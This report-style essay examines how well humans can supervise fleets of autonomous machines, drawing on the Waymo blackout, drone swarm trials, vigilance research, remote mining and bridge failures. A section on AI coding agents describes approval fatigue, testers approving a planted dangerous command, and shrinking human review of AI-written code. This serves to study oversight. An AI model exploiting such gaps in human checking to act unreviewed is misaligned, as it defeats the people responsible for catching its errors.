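Averages are reasonable as long as the machines' problems are unrelated. One truck meeting a fallen rock doesn't make the truck in the next pit more likely to meet one. But a cloudburst, a lost positioning signal or a faulty software update can stop every machine in the same minute.

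Suppose all 300 machines in the worked case request help at once. At four minutes each, the requests take 1,200 minutes of work, which twelve reviewers need 100 minutes to clear. The average machine waits 48 minutes for a reviewer, compared with 43 seconds when requests are independent. Clearing the queue in ten minutes would take 120 reviewers. The wait is longer only because the requests arrive together, and this would hardly change the average request rate over a month.

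The queue lasts much longer if the cause persists. If the ground is so soft after the cloudburst that each machine gets stuck again after 16 minutes instead of 116, fan-out drops to 5, and twelve reviewers can keep up with only 60 machines. They answer three requests a minute, and each answer keeps a machine working for 16 minutes. At any moment about 48 machines are working, 12 are receiving help and 240 are waiting in a queue that takes 80 minutes to get through. The queue will not shrink until the ground dries or someone takes machines out of service.

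### The San Francisco blackout

Something like this happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also request confirmation from a remote assistant that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

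Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars handled the outages for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Nine minutes earlier, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted the company's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire.

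The filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside assistance. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis must be a count of stops, since there were only 829 cars in the area. That is an average of nearly two stops per car, as one would expect if a car that got past one dark signal soon reached another.

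At least three cars also hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, and an ambulance was 40 minutes late. City staff who tried to reach Waymo had to wait in a second queue. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026.

It isn't clear that Waymo had too few people. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If we assume every crossing needed a 30-second check, which probably overstates the number of checks, the work would have taken 58 hours in total, or 50 minutes for each of the 70 or so assistants on duty. They could just about have done it even if all the checks had fallen in the hour before the suspension. So either the checks took much longer than 30 seconds in the gridlock, many of the assistants were busy with other requests, or the queue worked badly.

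Soon after the event, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the handling of the request queue may have caused the delays, since poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff would explain. He also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If ten cars are stuck in a line, answering the ninth car's request is useless until someone has freed the first, and a system that treats each car separately may not account for this. A line of robotaxis formed behind a disabled one again on 4 July 2026, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), though Waymo blamed extreme congestion.

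CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports a competing explanation, that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. In that case, no number of assistants could have helped. Some cars may have lost their connection, but a surge of requests could only have come from cars that were still connected, and the company's filing describes slow answers, not lost contact.

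Critics disagreed about the remedy. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo said at the hearing that it had wanted riders to reach their destinations. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 paper on fan-out, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, likewise argued that Waymo needs a workforce that can expand in an emergency. But Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human interference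 would make the cars safer.

Waymo has mostly tried to reduce the number of requests. It now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and less reason to request confirmation. SFCTA adds that the company has created a triage system for operational problems, but would not tell the city when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

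Reducing requests is probably a better place to start than adding staff, because problems with a shared cause often have a shared answer. In the worked case, one four-minute decision applied to all 300 machines would replace 100 minutes of separate decisions. Clearing the same queue in ten minutes with extra staff would require 108 more reviewers at no notice. However, a wrong shared decision would also apply to all 300 machines. Waymo's new alert recognises dark traffic signals, but the earthquake that worries Koopman would raise different questions.

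Waymo could not have predicted what happened that evening from an average ratio. Neglect time shrank to the time it took to drive from one dark traffic signal to the next, the checks may well have taken longer, and the requests were no longer independent. A project with 300 machines therefore needs another calculation besides fan-out. For each event that could stop the whole fleet, its planners should work out how long the people on duty would take to clear the queue, and whether the machines can safely wait that long.

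## How well do people check the machines they supervise?

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer with four minutes for a decision will judge it correctly. Experiments give this assumption mixed support. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports field trials in which one person directed about a hundred robots and was overloaded only about 3% of the time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when testers approved a software agent's commands one by one, only about one in seven stopped a dangerous command that the researchers had planted.

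The person directing the robots gave them orders and left them to carry those out, while the testers had to notice one bad request among many harmless ones. A reviewer on an engineering project has to both direct the machines and notice the occasional bad request.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The robot trials were part of OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, and the last took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A "swarm commander" wearing a virtual reality headset sat in a room with no view of the robots and sent small drones and wheeled rovers through a mock town to find targets and hazards. On the main test days, 81 to 93 of the swarm's robots were real. The rest were simulated, but the commander handled them the same way.

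The robots did most of the work without help. The team wrote a mission plan in advance and tested it in simulation. During the mission, the commander chose a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, and software picked nearby robots with suitable cameras. Each robot planned its own route, avoided obstacles and tried to free itself if other robots blocked its way. When a drone's battery ran low, it flew back and another could take its place.

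People in the field changed batteries, watched for safety problems and walked through the launch area to revive drones that the exercise's mock enemies had disabled. Someone else ran the dispatch software, and the experimenter relayed radio messages to and from the commander. As with Rio Tinto's trucks, a ratio of one person to a hundred machines doesn't count the rest of the crew.

The original paper's estimates show that commanders were overloaded in eight of the twelve shifts, but only about 3% of the time. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates were above the overload threshold. These results are consistent with two accounts that seem to conflict. IEEE Spectrum says commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time, while in Mobility Engineering Technology's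 *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that they crossed the threshold "frequently", though for a few minutes at a time.

Overload was also concentrated in the busiest periods. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander launched as many robots as possible at once and kept them moving. In those 35 minutes, 16% of the workload estimates were above the overload threshold, about five times the overall rate. The commander created some of the extra work by choosing to step in early when robots were blocked, instead of waiting for them to clear the blockage themselves, as commanders normally do. The longest unbroken overload that day lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. It came just after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out which robots were still active and which needed new batteries.

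These results are encouraging for people who direct fleets, but the study had limitations. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped develop the system. Their shifts lasted between one and three and a half hours, rather than ten. The job was largely visual, but the headset had no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from an existing model for visual workload. Most importantly for reviewers, the study measured the commanders' workload but not how many robot errors they missed.

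Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, studied monitoring drones separately from directing them. In their first study, five experienced military operators monitored the health of simulated drones. They began with a paper checklist, comparing 13 readings for one drone at a time. Each drone took five minutes, so checking five would have taken 25. After the researchers improved the displays and added moderate automation, one operator could supervise up to 15 drones efficiently. An operator who also had to manage the drones' missions and cameras could supervise at most three.

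Above that limit, teams usually did better than one person with the same number of drones, except when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because the team then had to spend effort on coordination. The exception supports giving all the machines in one pit to one reviewer, which conflicts with the case for a shared queue. A project could combine the two by sending a pit's requests to the reviewer who knows that pit, or to someone else if that reviewer is busy.

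### Why reviewers miss errors

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that.

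Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, also found that people in a simulated self-driving car detected far fewer road hazards as the 40-minute drive went on. A ten-hour shift is 15 times as long as that drive. Reviewers who spend part of their shift answering requests have more to keep them alert than Mackworth's observers did. But a reviewer who only watches a screen probably needs to change tasks well within the first hour.

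Reviewers also miss rare faults more often than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything give up each search sooner. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2023), in *Taking Prevalence Effects on the Road*, found a similar effect with hazards in short videos of traffic.

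People may therefore check a machine less well as it improves. Suppose one in every 1,000 recorded decisions in the worked case is wrong. Each reviewer has time for 105 four-minute checks per shift, so a reviewer who picks decisions at random will come across a wrong one about once every ten shifts. Wrong decisions would then be much rarer than the tools in the hardest version of the luggage experiment.

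Airports deal with this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. Screeners then find weapons more often, and managers learn how many the screeners miss. A construction project could do the same with false survey records, as long as the reviewer's answer to a planted record never reaches a machine. Five planted records per reviewer per shift would take 20 of the 420 usable minutes. That seems a reasonable use of time, because the project would otherwise have almost no way to measure how well its reviewers check.

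Another cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough independently. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to events shown on their instruments. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the events. Students with an aid responded to only 59% of the events that the aid failed to point out, although they had the same instruments. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

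Experience makes people less likely to follow a machine's mistakes, but it doesn't eliminate the tendency. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of scans when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A project might reduce this bias by showing reviewers the survey and the drawing first, and the machine's conclusion only after they have reached their own. This would take longer, so it makes more sense for foundations than for truck routes.

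Automation also affects how well people cope when it fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, people performed better in routine operation, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. On this evidence, software that highlights an unusual settlement reading is less likely to impair a reviewer's judgement than software that recommends accepting the foundation.

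This trade-off is less certain for experienced crews. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for it among licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Many laboratory experiments use students and simple tasks, whereas licensed operators train regularly for failures. Construction reviewers probably fall in between, since many will know the work well but few will have practised taking over when a fleet fails.

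### Approving one action at a time

Some of the best recent measurements of how people check autonomous work come from software engineering. AI coding agents are programs that plan a task, write code and run commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

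Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are harmless, so a careful person would approve them too, and the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The experiment with a planted command is better evidence because everyone should have refused that command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for Anthropic. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect on the computer. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

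Testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as requests accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work or an engineer responsible for a trench. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in people scoring poorly. But even if the testers had caught several times as many dangerous commands, they would have missed many.

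People also find ways to avoid constant permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used a mode that skips them or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Managers who require approval for every small movement a machine makes can expect similar shortcuts, such as a reviewer approving a whole screen of requests with one click.

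Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan offers more to disagree about than a single command, and a person may reject a sound plan merely because they prefer another, so this figure doesn't measure how often users catch errors. But it suggests that people engage with requests that are infrequent and concern something they have an opinion about.

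In the worked case, a reviewer who had to approve every recorded decision for 25 machines would reach the fiftieth decision after 12 minutes. If one decision in 1,000 were wrong, the fleet would make 30 errors in the shift. Reviewers who caught 5% of them, as the testers did late in their sessions, would stop one or two.

Careful checks of a random sample would do no better. Reviewers have time to check only 4% of decisions carefully, and that sample would contain one or two of the 30 wrong ones, so even perfect reviewers would miss the other 28 or 29. Careful checking therefore helps only if the project can direct it to the decisions most likely to be wrong or to cause serious harm.

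### When the work grows faster than the reviewers

Developers also review code after an agent has written it. They submit changes as pull requests, proposals to alter a shared body of code, and a colleague usually looks at each one before it becomes part of the product. The software that handles pull requests records each review and comment, so researchers can see how checking changes when output rises.

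*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests submitted per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. By the end of the study period, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests.

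The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The pull requests also got longer, with the median rising from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
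| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, and pull requests beyond it received a quick approval or none. Reviewers who were twice as busy probably didn't read each longer change as closely as before, although some may have approved a change without comment because they read it closely and found nothing wrong.

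Careful review also stayed slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written comment took more than about 63 hours from the first work to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more work bypassed this kind of review. A contractor under pressure to keep machines busy could easily bypass it too, which would make the project's bottleneck appear solved.

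When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review. Reviewers did not treat AI-written code more leniently than other code, but the attention available for all code declined.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 other organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds. Review was rarest for what the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. The review rate for this group fell from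 about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects that were active throughout.

Results from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, are harder to interpret. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, although those from four of the five agents received more comments. The paper suggests that agents' changes may be smaller and more focused, in which case faster approval could be reasonable. Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of how well people check.

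In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. These developers set limits before an agent starts, plan the work with it, watch it run and review the result. Because agent-written code is hard to review, some treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

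Relying on tests is sensible if the tests cover whatever might go wrong. Similarly, a reviewer on a building site might accept an embankment because every density reading passed. If the machines took readings only where the roller had compacted the soil well, the reviewer would not know whether the rest of the embankment was dense enough.

### What flat revert rates show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the thinner review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo changes already in the product, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same part of the code than with a new feature.

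He and colleagues also describe the share of pull requests that developers merged into the product as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. The unmerged share therefore rose by two-thirds, from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more bad work, or developers may have abandoned more of what their agents produced.

The revert figures are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They say much less about whether people were reviewing well, because a revert happens only if a defect gets past review, somebody notices it and undoing the change is the easiest remedy. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 50 defects, reviewers catch ten of them, and a fifth of the remaining 40 lead to a revert. That makes eight reverts. If reviewers start catching only five defects, there will be nine. The reviewers' catch rate has halved, but one more revert in 1,000 changes would be almost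 impossible to distinguish from chance. (These figures are invented, but the result is similar whenever reviewers catch only a small share of defects.)

The flat rate has several other possible explanations. The automated reviewers that the company introduced may have caught defects that people no longer caught. Human review may not have caught many defects even before then, since people were already approving about half of all pull requests without comment. Developers may have labelled mainly their safer changes as AI-written, which would affect the comparison of follow-up fixes. And some problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, take longer to appear than the study lasted. He and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out harm to quality.

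### From software to physical work

Software is unusually well suited to letting machines work with little human checking. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call it an exception because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. A developer can run thousands of tests in minutes, but engineers commonly judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, and by then the machines may have built on top of it.

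Mistakes are also much harder to undo on a building site. A developer can often revert a change with a single command, but a contractor who finds a bad foundation may have to demolish the wall above it. People tolerate more defects when fixing them is expensive, so a low rate of rework in construction would be even weaker evidence of good review than a low revert rate in software.

Physical work is easier to check than code in one respect. A surveyor can measure whether a trench is in the right place without understanding how the excavator's software computed its movements, while a code reviewer may have to follow the agent's reasoning line by line.

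The findings about attention probably carry over best, since they have already appeared in tasks as different as watching a dial, searching luggage and reading breast scans. The exact percentages will not carry over. Software testers caught 13.6% of dangerous decisions, for example, but a ground engineer might catch more or fewer.

A project can test its own reviewers by planting errors and measuring the share they catch. If that share falls when the fleet grows from 100 machines to 200, the project has good reason not to go to 300 with the same twelve people, even if the amount of rework hasn't changed and no machine is waiting for an answer.

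## What does remote supervision lose compared with engineers on site?

Tests with planted errors measure how well reviewers check the evidence they receive, but not what that evidence leaves out. A remote reviewer can't hear an engine straining in wet clay or walk around a machine to look behind it. Remote earthmoving in Japan, mining in Australia and robotaxis in the United States offer some evidence of which losses matter. Poor vision and errors in the site map seem to cause the most problems, while the lack of vibration and short signal delays cause fewer than one might expect.

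### Sight, sound and the feel of the machine

Landslides and eruptions make many Japanese sites too dangerous for drivers, so contractors there have operated machines remotely on nearly 200 projects since 1969. Hashimoto, Yamauchi and colleagues (2022), in *Study on Causes of Decreased Construction Efficiency in Unmanned Construction System*, tried to find out why this work is slow. Four experienced operators drove a 12-tonne excavator to an object, picked it up, moved it and set it down. They started in the cab, and the researchers then changed one thing at a time:

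- camera pictures in a headset replaced the direct view
- a copy of the driver's seat away from the machine removed the tilt, vibration and engine noise
- ordinary monitors replaced the headset
- a small joystick controller replaced the full-size levers.

The last setup is how contractors normally operate machines remotely. In this setup, the task took 2.2 times as long as it did from the cab. Working from camera pictures added 33% to 94% of the original time, and using the joysticks added 23% to 105%. Removing tilt, vibration and sound made almost no difference.

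These results are rough, since none of the four had operated a machine remotely before and all went through the setups in the same order. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that physical sensations may matter more on uneven ground or when breaking rock. But Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, report a similar result from an earlier Australian trial with a remote bulldozer, where picture quality affected performance most and motion cues added nothing.

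Operators miss those sensations more than the experiments suggest. In June 2026, Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism surveyed 20 contractors with recent experience of remote or automated work (*遠隔・自動施工に関する施工会社への調査結果について*). Operators said that in the cab they detect changes in the soil from the tilt of the machine and the sound of the engine, which is difficult to do from video alone. They also found depth hard to judge, and one foreman said that bumps and hollows don't show on a monitor.

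The survey and the experiments may both be right. Picking up a known object depends mostly on sight, but noticing that firm clay has turned soft, which is closer to a reviewer's job, may depend on feel. Neither source covers smell, but someone standing beside a machine might smell a fuel leak that the machine has no sensor to detect.

Other measurements of remote productivity vary. *Technology of Unmanned Construction System in Japan* (Chayama, Fujioka and colleagues, 2014) describes tests in which an excavator moved 22 to 34 cubic metres an hour under remote control and 52 to 56 with someone in the cab. Miyano's *無人化施工機械の操作映像向上化について* puts remote work at 60% to 70% of the normal rate. One contractor in the ministry's survey reported that remote digging was almost as efficient as digging from the cab, but its operators mostly watch the machine directly from a safe spot nearby. This fits the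 finding that relying on camera pictures causes much of the lost productivity.

All these figures are for driving, and autonomous machines drive themselves, so the figures don't mean that a remote reviewer does half the work of one on site. They matter when a machine gets stuck and someone has to take over. A recovery that takes ten minutes from the cab might take 22 minutes remotely. In the worked case, 20 of these recoveries would take 440 minutes, more than one reviewer's usable time in a shift.

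Engineers can replace some of the missing sensations. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe an Australian mine, Northparkes, where people loading ore remotely couldn't easily tell when the wheels were spinning. The mine added a slip sensor, and the wheels on the operator's display now change colour when they slip. It also fitted microphones, but operators leave the sound off because it is more of a nuisance than a help. In Hiroshima, a contractor is testing an indoor cockpit that vibrates and tilts, according to *施工会社からの話題提供* (2026). On the evidence so far, improving the cameras would probably be a better investment.

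### Looking where no camera points

Remote reviewers depend on camera placement for views that an engineer on site could usually get by walking a few steps. Chayama and colleagues cite an estimate that vision problems account for 29% of the efficiency lost in remote work, and that camera position accounts for 44% of that share.

Extra cameras help a remote supervisor only if the supervisor is looking at the right video. In 2019, a trainee at an Australian mine was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers, each with four cameras. While the trainee looked for a fault on one bulldozer, an excavator moved into the path of a second. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that the excavator was visible in the available video, but the main screen showed the bulldozer the trainee had selected. The second bulldozer reversed into the excavator and kept pushing for about 14 seconds. The excavator's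 driver was unhurt.

Errors in the site map are harder to catch remotely. At a mine in Western Australia in 2018, someone entered the wrong boundary for an autonomous drill. The drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers nearby, who could see the cones, called the control room to have it stopped. It stopped about 15 metres from another drill with an operator on board. A controller comparing the drill's position with the map would presumably have seen nothing wrong, because the map contained the error.

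A similar gap contributed to a collision in 2014. The control system had a new turning loop for autonomous trucks, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told the other drivers. A truck turned into the path of a water cart, whose driver had a screen for tracking the trucks but wasn't fully aware of where this one was going.

Adding reviewers in the same control room wouldn't solve this problem, because twelve people who check 300 machines against one map will all miss the same mistake in it.

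### Talking to crews and knowing the ground

Much of what a site engineer knows comes from conversation. For example, if a driver mentions that the water truck has just been up the ramp twice, the engineer can slow the haul trucks down. A remote engineer hears this only if someone decides it is worth a radio call.

Control room staff can't inspect the road themselves, so they rely on people in the mine to tell them about its condition. This information matters for safety. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 autonomous haul truck incidents that mines in Western Australia reported between 2010 and 2021. In ten of them, trucks lost their grip on wet roads, sometimes because a water truck had soaked the surface.

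Radio and telephone are poor substitutes for casual conversation. A crew member who calls can't see whether the controller is already dealing with two other people. Controllers, especially those with little field experience, also find it harder to build rapport with crews they rarely meet. Several controllers with experience of both kinds of mine had expected automation to make their jobs easier, but found they had more communication to handle than before.

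Some mines keep the control room for their loaders underground so its staff can talk to the crews more easily. At an automated coal face, miners alternate between underground shifts and shifts in a control room on the surface. This spreads out the tiring screen work and keeps their knowledge of the mine up to date.

Knowledge of one site only partly applies to the next. Contractors told the ministry that new remote operators need up to a week to learn to work a machine, and two weeks to a month to work steadily. When the digging area or haul route changes, operators need a few hours to adjust. Reviewers don't steer, so they may adapt faster, but someone who covers five changing sites probably knows each one less well than a resident engineer does.

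### Delays and dropped links

Signal delay is easier to measure than the other losses and has attracted more political attention. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also asked the seven companies how long a signal takes to travel one way between a vehicle and its remote staff. A dash means the office's report gives no figure.

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
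| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 milliseconds | – |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 milliseconds | – |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the vehicle, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | undisclosed | undisclosed |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

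Slower machines tolerate longer delays. Chayama and colleagues report Japanese tests in which skilled excavator operators could cope with a delay of 1.5 seconds for rough work and one second for more detailed work. A link combining about 80 km of optical fibre with a local wireless network had a delay of 0.8 seconds or less.

For a stationary machine that needs advice, these delays hardly matter. Waymo's overseas staff add about 0.2 seconds to a round trip, while the average machine in the worked case waits 43 seconds for a free reviewer. Delay matters much more when a person has to stop a moving machine. A haul truck travelling at 47 km/h covers 6.5 metres in half a second, before the reviewer has reacted.

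Losing the link altogether is worse than a short delay. In 2019, an autonomous truck stopped when its Wi-Fi failed, then reversed into a parked truck after the connection returned. A lost link can also send people towards a machine when nobody is sure what it will do next. Later in 2019, two trucks at a Western Australian mine lost contact, and two workers went to move them. One truck moved forward as a worker entered the cab. The other started moving as the second worker was about to board, and the worker had to step out of the way. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that the trucks had only paused, and that they resumed work when the crew switched off the signals from their own vehicles.

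### When a machine acts on a wrong answer

Even with a working link, the remote person can be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes such a case in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A person in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

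It seems unlikely that the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture, two possibilities Markey's office raises. The assistant was in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who don't need a US licence are overseas. The car had also already stopped for the bus when it sent the question, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have hidden the signals. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

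The case also casts doubt on the assurance all seven companies gave Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle may be able to reject advice that contradicts something it has clearly detected, such as a pedestrian in its path. It is less likely to do so when it has requested help because its software can't interpret the scene, since the software then has little basis for rejecting the answer.

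Being at the scene doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The drivers of five other vehicles passed the same bus illegally, though they could presumably see it directly.

In the worked case, the reviewers would answer 1,500 requests per shift, so a 1% error rate would mean 15 wrong answers. A wrong answer can delay work or, if it tells a machine to go when it should wait, injure someone. The project could require a second reviewer to confirm any answer that sets a stopped machine moving near people. Checking one request in 20 this way would take 300 minutes, or most of one reviewer's usable shift.

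Remote staff can also do less to help once something has gone wrong. In another case the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo car struck a student, who reported minor injuries. The car braked to a stop by itself. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, but could not do more for the student. An engineer on a building site could give first aid, keep others away from an unstable trench or signal a driver to stop.

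### A cracked bridge and a fallen wall

Two well-documented failures show why it also matters who is on site and what they are there to do.

In March 2018, a new pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami collapsed onto a busy road, killing six people. The NTSB's 2019 report attributes the collapse to errors in FIGG Bridge Engineers' design calculations, which an outside review had missed. Large cracks had given a visible warning. They appeared where one of the bridge's diagonal members met the deck, and they grew after crews moved the span into place.

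Staff from the contractor and the inspection firm photographed these cracks on site. The contractor sent pictures to FIGG, whose engineers first judged the cracks from a distance and concluded that they did not make the bridge unsafe. On the morning of the collapse, FIGG's engineers examined the cracks in person and repeated this conclusion at a meeting. A few hours later, the span fell while a crew was tightening steel rods inside the cracked member.

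Better photographs would probably not have prevented the collapse, since a visit didn't change the engineers' minds. The NTSB criticised FIGG's lead engineer for failing to recognise what the cracks meant and for not having outside engineers review the repair plan. It also faulted the contractor, the designer, the inspection firm, the university and the state transport department for not halting the work and closing the road. The people on site had a chance to prevent the deaths but deferred to the designer's judgement. A site inspector needs the authority to stop work when something looks badly wrong, even if a more senior engineer elsewhere disagrees.

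The collapse of a school wall in Edinburgh is a stronger argument for having engineers on site. In January 2016, about nine tonnes of brickwork fell from Oxgangs Primary School during a storm. No one was hurt, but on another day children could easily have been standing there. The city later closed 17 schools built under the same contract while engineers checked them.

The architect John Cole's 2017 *Report of the Independent Inquiry into the Construction of Edinburgh Schools* found that the bricklayers had not set the metal ties between the wall's inner and outer layers deeply enough into the mortar. The contractors' quality checks missed this, and the city relied on those checks without enough independent inspection of its own. The inquiry also criticised the project's poor records. Cole recommended that clients make more use of independent inspectors, such as clerks of works, who watch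 construction on the client's behalf.

Plenty of people were on that site while the wall went up, but no one independent of the builders looked at the ties before the next course of bricks covered them. After that, neither a visitor nor a camera could have seen the problem without opening up the wall. The lesson for a project with autonomous machines is that an inspector's timing and independence matter as much as the hours spent on site.

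### The case for supervising from a distance

Keeping people away from a dangerous site is the best reason for remote supervision. In December 1996, a debris flow in the mountains of northern Nagano killed 14 workers who were repairing earlier damage. Imai, a local contractor, began operating machines remotely the following year. On 15 June 2026, another debris flow in the area filled an excavation being prepared for concrete. After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, operators dismantled damaged buildings from a shielded room 500 metres away, as Chayama and colleagues describe.

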